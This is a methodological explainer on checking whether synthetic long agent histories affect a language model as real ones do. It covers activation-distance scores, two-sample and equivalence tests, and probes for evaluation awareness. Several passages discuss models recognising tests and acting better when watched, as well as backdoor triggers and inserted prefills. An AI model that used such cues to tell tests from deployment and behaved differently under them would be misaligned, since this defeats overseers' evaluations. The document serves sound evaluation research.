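# Comparing how a language model responds to synthetic and real long-run states

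## What a long-run state is and why realistic text is not enough

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. In a short chat, those may be a question and a few instructions. When the model works as an agent, reading files and running commands for hours, they can number in the hundreds of thousands. Developers and outside testers want to know how a model behaves that late in a session, because it may act well at the start but not near the end. Running a real session that long is slow and expensive, so testers often supply a constructed history and let the model continue from it. How useful such a test is depends on whether the constructed history affects the model as a real one would.

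A long-run state is everything that affects a model's next response late in a long conversation or agent session: messages, tool results, summaries, stored notes and the environment its tools can reach. A synthetic state is a long-run state that testers wrote, simulated or assembled, rather than one that arose in real use. The text part of either kind sits in the model's context window, which is the text the model can draw on when it responds. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the window includes the operator's standing instructions, every message, all tool results and the tool definitions. It holds up to a million tokens on recent Claude models.

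An agent's context can be cut down during a long session, however. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes an agent that reads eight research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each. Compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary once it reaches a set size, by default 150,000 tokens. Tool-result clearing replaces old results with short placeholders and keeps only the record that each call took place. The agent can also write notes to outside storage and read them back in a later session. Late in the job, the model may therefore be working from a summary of its earlier work, some placeholders and notes from a previous session. A tester who writes out the same job as one complete transcript has created a state that the product would never have produced.

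### Cheap ways to build a late state

The most direct method is to write the history, usually with another model's help. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of this in *SynAE*, a framework for scoring synthetic agent histories. They masked some of the words in real instructions and had a language model fill the gaps. They also gave a model up to five real conversations as examples and asked for a new one, and they ran NVIDIA's commercial data generator.

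Simulated users are a halfway option between synthetic and real states. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had a small model play the user across 30 open-ended topics while the evaluated model wrote its own replies. Those replies are on-policy text, meaning the evaluated model generated them in that context. Text from any other source is off-policy.

Replayed logs start from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model, kept the opening part fixed and had an unreleased model write the next response. The fixed part is called the prefix, and generating a new response from it is called resampling. The user's words are authentic, but the earlier model wrote the previous assistant turns, so they are off-policy for the new model.

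Testers can also insert a prefill, which is text in the model's own turns that the model did not generate there. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted prefills in the model's reasoning, in roughly the first 25 words of its answer, and as a complete earlier turn. A generated summary works similarly. The tester writes what compaction might have left behind and starts the model from there, without running the session that the summary describes.

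### What an exact replay guarantees

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input through a series of steps called layers. At each layer and each token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called its activations. The weights that govern this computation stay fixed after training. In a model that works left to right, the activations at position *t* depend only on the tokens up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, so they can be written as a function h(x₁, …, xₜ). The model has no clock and does not tire, so six hours of work can influence the next token only through the tokens that work left in the context.

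A tester who feeds the same tokens to the same weights therefore reproduces the real activations. It makes no difference whether the model produced the history over an afternoon or the tester pasted it in a second ago.

Rounding is a small exception. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends partly on how many requests a server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how the resulting differences in the last digits can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, even when the model always takes the top-scoring one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Outputs varied across them, though 32-bit arithmetic brought the variance close to zero. Before interpreting a small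 difference, a tester should measure this noise by replaying the same real state several times on the same equipment.

A converse result limits what a raw comparison of activations can show. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard training conditions, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activations. A synthetic history that differs from a real one by a single comma therefore produces different activations, so finding a difference is uninformative by itself. The important questions are how large the difference is compared with the ordinary spread among real sessions, and whether it changes the model's behavior.

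### Where the differences enter

Exact replay is difficult because a saved transcript does not record tokens. Many agents resend the whole conversation as structured text on every turn, and the server rebuilds the tokens from it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) traces this process for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight OpenAI models. The rebuilt prompt omits earlier reasoning and formats tool calls differently, and the same words may be split into different tokens. *T1* (2026), on training agents for terminal work, reports similar problems, including altered whitespace in tool calls. Both *T1* and *Miles v0.1* (2026) address this by storing the original token IDs and passing them back unchanged.

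A tester needs a slightly different target. If the deployed product rebuilds its prompt on each turn, the rebuilt tokens are the real state, even if reasoning is missing from them. The tester therefore needs a record of the list of tokens that the server actually fed to the model at that moment.

Reasoning can also disappear because a provider protects it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check, applied to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that compares each encrypted record of earlier reasoning with the messages, tools and instructions that came before it. If any of these have been edited, the request fails unless the developer chooses to drop the affected reasoning. An outside tester who changes one early tool result in a real session must therefore drop the reasoning that followed it, so the model cannot see it.

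Inventing content can introduce inconsistencies between sentences that are each plausible. When SynAE replaced "art" with "sporting" in a user's request for attractions, the assistant's next line could still offer museums or concerts.

Turns from another model are harder to spot. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared replies by Llama and Qwen models that sounded alike to a reader. Each model still predicted the next token with more confidence when continuing its own reply than the other's. The gap was about zero in models of 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion, so the result of a check on a small model may not hold for a large one.

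Formatting can reveal that a history is synthetic even when the visible text is realistic. In one test, Wang and colleagues found that their software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and that these tags appeared only in the raw requests. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags when judging who had written the turns, and removing them changed the results. A synthetic history can also lack something that real sessions contain. On some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's servers insert a count of the remaining tokens after each tool call, and a history written by hand will lack this count unless the tester knows to add it.

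Finally, the replay argument covers tokens but not the outside world. An agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and network services. Restoring the text restores the activations up to the model's next response. If the model then tries to open a file that no longer exists, the tool returns an error that did not occur in the real session, and the two runs diverge from that point.

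### Similar text and similar effect

Checks on synthetic data often start with the text's length, topic and vocabulary, but data can pass these checks and still make a model respond differently than real data would. Suppose a tester has 100 real sessions in which a coding agent moves a customer database to a new server, and 100 synthetic ones. All of them run to 80,000 tokens and contain the log lines "customer table updated" and "backup completed". Both sets use the same words in the same quantities, so they would pass any such comparison. In the real sessions the update comes before the backup, so the backup is current. The generator reversed the order, so in the synthetic sessions the backup is out of date. The user then asks the agent to delete the old table. The model deletes it in 90 of the real sessions, but in 85 of the synthetic ones it stops to make a new backup.

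Suppose the tester changes the customer's name, the file paths, the date format and the spelling in the real histories, so that almost every line looks different. If the model then deletes the table in 91 cases instead of 90, the changes have had no effect that this test can detect.

SynAE measured both situations. As Wang and colleagues increased the number of real examples given to their generator from zero to five, its vocabulary overlap with the real data rose from 0.39 to 0.68 and the gap in word frequencies halved. Both measures improved with each added example, but the synthetic outputs covered less of the range of the real ones with three examples than with one. Wang and colleagues also ran three test agents on real tasks and on two synthetic sets that differed only in the generator's randomness setting. One agent succeeded on 96% of the real tasks, 64% of the less random synthetic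 set and 30% of the more random one. Another scored 100% on all three. The same change in the data therefore sharply lowered one agent's score without changing another's. However, a perfect score leaves no room for a difference to show, and faulty reference answers in the synthetic sets could account for part of the first agent's decline.

### Three ways to compare

The standard, then, has to be the effect on the model under test. Researchers look for that effect in three places.

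Researchers compare activations to find out whether a synthetic state puts the model into an internal condition that real states also produce. The activation vectors always differ somewhat, so researchers measure how far the synthetic ones fall outside the range of the real ones, or compare particular properties that can be read from the vectors. They usually read these properties with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. They often measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if a probe for detecting tests gives two test transcripts scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two deployment transcripts scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the test transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing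 gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in actual use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real production conversations.

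That experiment is an example of the second kind of comparison, discrimination by a model, which tests whether the transcripts contain enough information to tell real from synthetic. In a common form, researchers show a judge model one real and one synthetic transcript and record how often it picks the synthetic one as real. This rate is called the realism win rate. But the judge can be a different model from the one under test, and one model can miss a cue that another uses.

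Testers can compare the model's later behavior to see whether it does the same things, equally often, after synthetic states as after real ones, which is the question closest to their purpose. Because models choose tokens partly at random, a single response from each proves little, so testers collect many and apply a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. The comparison can miss differences in behaviors that the testers didn't think to count.

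A tester who measures only whether a model detects inserted text can misjudge whether the text changes the model's answers. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues prefilled the start of an answer with a preference that Claude Opus 4.5 did not hold, the model identified the insertion but went along with it in 28% of trials. When they inserted a complete earlier turn instead, the model returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion in 28% of trials.

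### Deciding what counts as real

All three comparisons need a reference set of real sessions, and testers should define that set before they collect results. Otherwise they can explain away a mismatch by redefining what the synthetic states were meant to resemble.

The main study by Williams and colleagues shows how specific the definition has to be. Its reference was about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, employees, developers using the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. A synthetic state that matches this traffic may not match a company's coding agent. For that setting, the researchers assembled a separate set of about 120,000 internal Codex sessions.

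The period the real data comes from also matters. For the typical category of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tracked, rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The tester also has to decide how to sample sessions of different lengths. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns at random, so a fifty-turn conversation had fifty times as many chances of selection as a one-turn conversation. Sampling whole conversations would yield far fewer late states. A tester interested in the two-hundredth turn has to make sure that the real set contains enough sessions that long.

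## Measuring whether synthetic states fall outside the real range of activations

After choosing a set of real sessions, a tester can compare them with synthetic ones most directly by using the model's activations. The tester runs the model over every real and synthetic history, records activations at matching points, and reduces each state to one list of numbers. Some synthetic states may lie where no real state does, or all of them may lie among the real states but cover only a small part of their range. These two faults need different measurements, and both require access to the model's internals. Outside testers have that access for open-weight models but rarely for models they reach through an API.

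### An idea from software testing

The method began with small image classifiers. Testers used to judge a set of test images partly by how many of the network's units it activated strongly. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, replaced this count with a score called surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual a new image's activations are compared with the network's activations on its training images. One version estimates the density of training activations around the new image's activations and takes the negative logarithm. Another finds the training image in the same predicted class whose activations are nearest to the new image's, then divides that distance by the distance from that training image's activations to the nearest ones in any other class.

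Kim and colleagues tested the distance version on images altered slightly to fool the network. Depending on the attack, it separated altered images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.970 to 0.994 on handwritten digits and 0.717 to 0.928 on a harder set of object photographs.

Surprise adequacy scores how surprising a test input is relative to the training data. Its developers wanted inputs to be surprising, up to a point, because such inputs were more likely to expose errors. When checking synthetic states, the reference is a set of real long-run states instead of the training data, and a high score counts against the synthetic state. The amount of computation can also be an obstacle. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that engineers at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras, tried surprise adequacy but chose another metric, partly because the calculation did not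 scale to their data.

Researchers have since applied similar scores to language models, mostly to flag harmful or unfamiliar inputs. Most of the evidence on how well the scores work therefore comes from short prompts and conversations, so a tester should expect to repeat the basic checks on long sessions.

### Turning a session into one vector

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector produces about 10 billion numbers over an 80,000-token session. The tester has to discard nearly all of them, and the choice of what to keep affects which differences the tester can still see.

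The best layer varies from model to model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the effects of backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle-to-late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. A poor choice of layer can reverse the result. Kim and colleagues' density score had an AUROC of only 0.38 on one attack at the last hidden layer of their digit classifier, so altered images generally scored as more ordinary than untouched ones. Its AUROC exceeded 0.99 at each of the three other layers they tried. A tester should therefore record several layers spread through the model.

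The most natural token position to measure is the last one before the model responds, since the model computes its next token from there. Later tokens can also draw on earlier positions directly, so the tester may want to measure the ends of earlier turns too. The positions must be of the same kind in both sets. If the real states end on a tool result and the synthetic ones end on a user message, the activations will differ for that reason alone.

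Many methods instead pool the vectors, combining those from many tokens into one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, averages the vectors from the second-to-last layer. Averaging takes little compute, but it hides some differences completely. If one number in the vector alternates between −1 and +1 throughout a real session and stays at 0 throughout a synthetic one, both sessions average 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy example of this failure, in which two kinds of sequence have indistinguishable means. A similar pattern appears in text. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that synthetic conversations broadly matched real ones in average emotional tone, but their tone varied much less from turn to turn.

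Averaging also dilutes local faults. A 50-token tool result with an impossible timestamp makes up less than 0.1% of an 80,000-token average. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in robot-control models, avoids this by computing a distance at each token position and keeping the largest. But the largest of 80,000 distances will tend to exceed the largest of 8,000, so this works only if both sets have the same number of positions.

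In long sessions, how a model's internal state changes from turn to turn may carry information that no single state does. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether the state kept moving in a consistent direction across turns and whether its spread grew or shrank. Before runs had finished, these two signals separated those that would succeed from those that would fail, on four tasks and three models. Real sessions that are going badly can thus differ internally from those going well. If the reference contains only successful sessions, a realistic synthetic failure will look out of range.

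Even one pooled vector usually has too many dimensions for the number of real sessions. With 500 sessions and 4,096 numbers per vector, the real states vary in at most 499 independent directions, and the formulas below break down in the rest. The usual remedy is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the real states vary most and keeps, say, the top 50. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a similar projection for one of its scores because it had few samples relative to dimensions.

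But the discarded directions may be the important ones. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the clearest anomalies appeared where normal inputs varied little. A formatting tag that never occurs in real sessions could move the activations in a direction where real activations barely vary, and the reduction would remove that direction. To catch this, the tester can also measure the length of the discarded part and check whether it is larger for synthetic states.

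### Scoring one state

The tester next divides the real sessions into a reference part and a held-out part. The reference part supplies the principal components, a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a state x is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from the mean, in units of the normal spread in that direction. Suppose real states have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second, and the axes are uncorrelated. The point (3, 0) has distance √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has distance √(2.25/0.25) = 3. The second point is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is more unusual because real states vary little along that axis. In tests on robot-inspection video, *World Model Failure Classification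 and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar cases better than ordinary distance, which ignores this spread.

Mahalanobis distance treats the real states as a single oval cloud. Real sessions may instead form separate clumps, such as database migrations and bug fixes, with an empty gap between them. The mean then falls in the gap, and a synthetic state there gets a very low distance although no real state resembles it. Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem:

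dₖ(x) = ‖x − r₍ₖ₎‖

Here r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference state to x. The tester should rescale the axes first, or the axis with the largest variance will dominate the distance. The tester should also exclude reference states from the same session as x, because states from one session resemble each other far more than states from separate sessions do.

Agreement between these scores is weaker evidence than it appears. Johnston and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another. They then fitted detectors only on the cases with correct answers. Mahalanobis distance and a score based on local neighbors performed similarly across tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97, so where one failed the other usually did too. Neither was reliable, and on questions about city populations,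 detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49, no better than guessing, on Llama.

A raw distance has no meaning by itself. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 for language-model activations. The held-out real states supply the scale. If there are m of them and b score at least as high as a synthetic state, the chance of a real state scoring that high is estimated as

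p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

With 99 held-out states, a synthetic state that scores above all of them gets p = 0.01. This estimate assumes that the held-out states come from different sessions. The reference states can't be used for this comparison because μ and Σ were fitted to them, which makes their scores too low. *World Model Failure Classification* found that Mahalanobis distance tended to overfit in this way. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of 2,160 held-out conversations exceeded it, so about 22 conversations determined it. With 100 held-out sessions, a 1% threshold would depend on only one.

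A score can also be suspiciously low. The squared Mahalanobis distance of real states averages about the number of dimensions, so about 50 for 50 dimensions. If the squared distances of 200 synthetic states average 10, none of them will be flagged as outliers, but as a group they are much too close to the center.

### Comparing two whole sets

Scores for individual states can't show whether a synthetic set has enough variety. Suppose half of the real sessions have a cooperative user and half an impatient one, but the generator writes only cooperative users. Every synthetic state would be normal in a real session, but a tester using them would never see how the model treats an impatient user.

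A two-sample test compares the sets as wholes. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that gives 1 when two states are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. A frequent choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly similarity fades. In many applications, researchers set it to the median distance between pairs of points. If X and X′ are random real states and Y and Y′ are random synthetic ones, then

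MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

where E means the average. In words, the measure adds the similarity within each set and subtracts twice the similarity between them. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate it, which leaves out the comparison of each state with itself, since that would inflate the similarity within each set.

The cooperative-user example shows how MMD detects missing variety. Suppose two states have a similarity of 1 if they have the same kind of user and 0.1 if they don't. The average similarity is then 0.55 among real states, 0.55 between real and synthetic states, and 1 among synthetic states. MMD² is therefore 0.55 + 1 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.45, whereas a synthetic set with the real mix of users would give 0. *Gram-MMD* (2026) describes the same effect in image sets, where a tight cluster of plausible images inside the real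 range still has a large MMD because it covers so little of that range.

To check whether a measured MMD could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the real and synthetic labels and recalculates the MMD. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) repeats the shuffle 1,000 times. If the true labeling gives a larger value than 95% of the shuffles, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

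MMD does not show which fault produced it, so it helps to report simpler measures too. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), which forecasts a language model's activations before the model starts to answer, reports MMD alongside the ratio of forecast variance to observed variance. The ideal ratio is 1, and a ratio of 0.3 for synthetic states would suggest that they vary too little.

Real late states are scarce and synthetic ones are easy to generate, so the two sets often differ greatly in size. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a test for unequal samples and applies it to language model activations. The test pools the two sets and counts how many points in the reference set, here the real states, have another reference point as their nearest neighbor. If 100 real states are thoroughly mixed with 300 synthetic ones, about a quarter of the real states should have a real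 nearest neighbor. A much higher share indicates that the sets occupy different regions.

A classifier can also serve as a two-sample test, an approach that *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) examined in detail. The tester labels each state as real or synthetic, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy â on the remaining n states. With equal numbers of each kind, guessing gives 50%, and the test statistic is

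z = (â − 0.5)/√(0.25/n)

Accuracy on the training part is uninformative here because, with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred states, a linear classifier can almost always separate any labeling perfectly, including a random one. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the classifier test is a poor choice for small sets because it must hold data back and so cannot use the full sample. The classifier test's advantage is that the tester can inspect the states it labels most confidently and look for the cue. High accuracy shows only that the sets differ. To measure whether the model represents a state as a test, researchers use probes trained on test and deployment labels.

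### Counting sessions instead of states

Suppose the classifier labels 60% of 200 held-out states correctly. The standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 0.035, so z is about 2.8. If the two sets were alike, accuracy this high would occur about once in 400 attempts.

That calculation assumes 200 independent states. Suppose instead that the tester took 10 states from each of 20 sessions. States from one session share a user, a task and most of their text, so the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. If the correlation within a session is 0.5, the variance is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

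1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 200 states are equivalent to about 36 independent ones (200/5.5), so the standard error rises to 0.083 and z falls to about 1.2. A z at least that high would occur by chance about one time in nine.

If states from one session appear in both the training and held-out parts of the data, the classifier can memorize that session's file names and recall its label. It will then score well even if synthetic sessions don't differ from real ones in general. The tester should therefore put all of a session's states in the same part, and shuffle labels by whole session in a permutation test. With three real and three synthetic sessions, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 no matter how many states each session supplies.

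Synthetic sessions are not independent of one another when they come from the same material, such as fifty sessions that a generator wrote from the same five examples, or twenty edited copies of one real session. The tester should group such sessions by the material they came from.

### How much real sessions differ from each other

To judge a gap between synthetic and real states, the tester also needs to know how much real sessions differ between weeks, users and regions.

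Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how prompts differ across periods, user groups and regions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. They used MAUVE, a score that compares how two collections of text are spread across groups of similar texts, where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean very different. Random splits of the English prompts scored 0.96. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, those from different user groups 0.61, and those from different regions 0.05. These scores come from embeddings of opening prompts, so scores for activations late in a run could be higher or lower. Still, a synthetic set that scores 0.6 against last month's traffic might be as close to it as this month's traffic is.

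The tester can build the same baseline from activations. Comparing random halves of the real data shows how much distance comes from sampling noise alone, and comparing weeks or users shows how much real use varies. The sets in these comparisons should be the same sizes as those in the main comparison, because estimates from small samples are noisier. Suppose that MMD is 0.03 between random halves, 0.06 to 0.10 between weeks and 0.09 between the synthetic and real sets. The synthetic states then differ from the real ones by more than sampling noise, but by no more than real sessions can differ from one week to another.

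The tester should fix the split in advance, like the reference set, and choose one that reflects variation the tester is willing to ignore. Regions in WildChat differ so much that almost any synthetic set could pass if the real data were split by region. A tester who wants to predict next month's behavior can ignore differences between weeks, but one who is testing for a single company's engineers should not accept differences as large as those among all users.

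Without a baseline, it is easy to mistake other differences between datasets for a gap between synthetic and real text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) measured how far several datasets lay from its synthetic training data. On one measure, fresh examples from the same synthetic source scored 0.02, while six outside datasets scored between 0.82 and 2.50. One of the six, a set of tool-use conversations, was also synthetic, yet at 2.11 it was farther away than four of the five real sets. Differences in topic and format must therefore account for much of the distance.

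In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), researchers trained simulated users on different real datasets and had them talk to the same assistant. Classifiers trained only on real conversations correctly identified a simulated user's source dataset 59.3% to 75.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Real datasets evidently have recognizable styles, which simulated users reproduce. A classifier that separates synthetic sessions from a company's real ones may therefore have detected that the generator was trained on another company's users.

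Sometimes the right real data is unavailable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries were ordinary traffic, while the benchmarks are supposed to resemble malicious traffic, and no large public collection of malicious traffic exists.

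### Showing that two sets are close enough

A two-sample test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the synthetic states are realistic, because the tester may have had too few sessions to detect a difference. The opposite problem appears with abundant data. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that two real-world distributions are never exactly alike, so a large enough sample will always reveal some difference. A careless tester with 10 sessions is therefore more likely to pass an ordinary test than a careful one with 100,000.

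An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin θ, the largest acceptable difference. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least θ, and the tester concludes that the difference is smaller only if the data reject that hypothesis.

The standard way to test equivalence on a single number is a pair of one-sided tests. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the tester compares average distance scores and accepts a difference of up to 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. An interval from −0.25 to 0.35 includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the interval extends past the margin, so it does not establish equivalence. An interval from −0.08 to 0.18 does. With a very large sample, the interval might run from 0.04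 to 0.06, in which case the sets differ significantly but are still equivalent for the tester's purpose.

Liu and Gandy extend this to whole distributions. Their more cautious test measures the MMD between the two samples and adds an allowance, η, for the distance that sampling error could be hiding. It estimates η by resampling each set many times and taking a high percentile of the resulting error. The sets count as equivalent if

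measured MMD + η < θ

Suppose the measured MMD is 0.08, η is 0.05 and θ is 0.15. The measured MMD plus η is 0.13, which is below θ, so the synthetic set passes. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with a tenth as many sessions η would be about 0.16, and the set would fail even if the measured MMD stayed at 0.08. Liu and Gandy also tried a quicker version based on a normal approximation. It had more power, but it produced too many false findings of equivalence when the margin was small. Both versions assume independent observations, so a tester with several states per session should use one state from each session or resample whole sessions.

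The margin is the hardest part to justify. Liu and Gandy suggest picking the smallest margin θ that gives the test a good chance, such as 80%, of passing two identical distributions, which ensures that the test is usable. But this margin grows as the sample shrinks, so a tester with little data gets a lenient standard. Real-versus-real distances are a better source because a margin based on them doesn't grow when the tester collects fewer synthetic sessions. If weeks of real use typically differ by an MMD of 0.10, a margin of 0.10 requires the synthetic states to be no farther from the reference than another week of real use would typically be.

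### Testing many layers

Comparing the two sets at 32 layers and five token positions with four scores takes 640 tests. At the 5% level, about 32 of them will appear significant even if the sets are identical. Reporting only the layer with the largest gap therefore doesn't show that the sets differ.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is safe but too strict here, because neighboring layers carry much of the same information. It also requires a lot of computation, because the threshold falls to about 0.00008 and a permutation test needs nearly 13,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used 60 to 80 shuffles in one experiment on simulated data, which is enough for a single test at the 5% level but far too few for this correction.

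A better approach is to shuffle the session labels, recalculate all 640 statistics on a common scale and record only the largest. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of largest values that chance produces. The tester then compares the largest value from the unshuffled data with that range. This method automatically accounts for the overlap between layers.

The tester can instead combine the layers into one score and test that. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) joins the outputs of probes at every layer into one vector and calculates its Mahalanobis distance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* scores each layer separately, then combines the scores in a way that allows for correlations between layers. A tester who prefers a single layer can choose it using one group of sessions and test it on another. A layer chosen on one model may not suit another model.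 On addition problems, Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector worked best at layer 10 of Llama and layer 25 of Mistral.

To claim that a synthetic set matches the real one at all 32 layers, the tester must show equivalence at each layer. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because each additional layer is another test that the claim could fail.

### Differences that do not matter

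A difference can be large, significant and well outside the real-versus-real range without mattering for the test. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and scored them against an English reference. A monitor that combined a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor still detected as many harmful conversations as before.

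The same monitor flagged only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed call had succeeded. A change of language moved the activations far more than these lies did, but the lies matter more to someone testing an agent's honesty. Activation distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a difference matters.

Seegmiller and Preum's results support the same conclusion. They compared models trained on prompts unlike the test prompts with models trained on data similar to the test prompts. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike, as measured by MAUVE, than prompts from different periods. Yet the mismatched models lost 87% of comparisons across user groups and only 44% across periods. The design may explain part of this gap, because both models in the comparison across periods had trained on some of the same months.

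The measured gap also depends on what is represented. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the user in coding conversations. The MAUVE similarity score between simulated and real data was 0.86 when the researchers compared the raw conversations, but only 0.22 when they compared descriptions of how the users behaved. The simulated conversations covered realistic topics, but the users in them did not act like real users.

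When a synthetic set fails, the tester should look for the cue responsible. Johnston and colleagues had reason to suspect such a cue in an earlier version of their data, where every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal prompt contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by using the name alone. After they varied the names and kept the test names out of the reference, Mahalanobis distance did the same or worse on every task but one.

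A tester can run a similar check by editing real sessions. For example, if the synthetic histories all use invented company names, the tester can put those names into held-out real sessions and score the sessions again. If the edited sessions move as far from the reference as the synthetic ones did, the names are enough to explain the gap. The tester can then generate responses from the edited and original sessions to see whether the names affect what the model does.

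## Reading test versus deployment from activations

A distance score reacts to anything unusual in a synthetic state, including a harmless change of language. A tester worried about evaluation awareness needs to know specifically whether the model's activations look more like those it has during a test or those it has in ordinary use. Researchers measure this with a linear probe trained on examples of both. The probe is easy to build and gives one number per state, but finding out what else besides a test can change that number is much harder.

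### Building the probe

The researcher starts with pairs of prompts that are as similar as possible, except that one describes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs, in which one prompt contained the line "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator."

The researcher runs the model on every prompt, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and averages them separately for test and deployment prompts. The probe is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

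v = (μ_test − μ_deploy) / ‖μ_test − μ_deploy‖

A new state with activations x gets the score

s(x) = v · x

which measures how far x lies along the direction from deployment to test. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for test prompts and (1, 1) for deployment prompts. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The test average then scores 6.4 and the deployment average 1.4. A new state at (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly closer to deployment. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, as Heidari and colleagues did, so that high scores mean deployment.

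Logistic regression is the main alternative. It learns weights w and an offset b that turn the activations into a probability:

P(test) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Logistic regression usually fits its training data better because it adjusts the weights to separate the two groups as well as possible. Both methods pick up any feature that differs between the groups, even one unrelated to testing.

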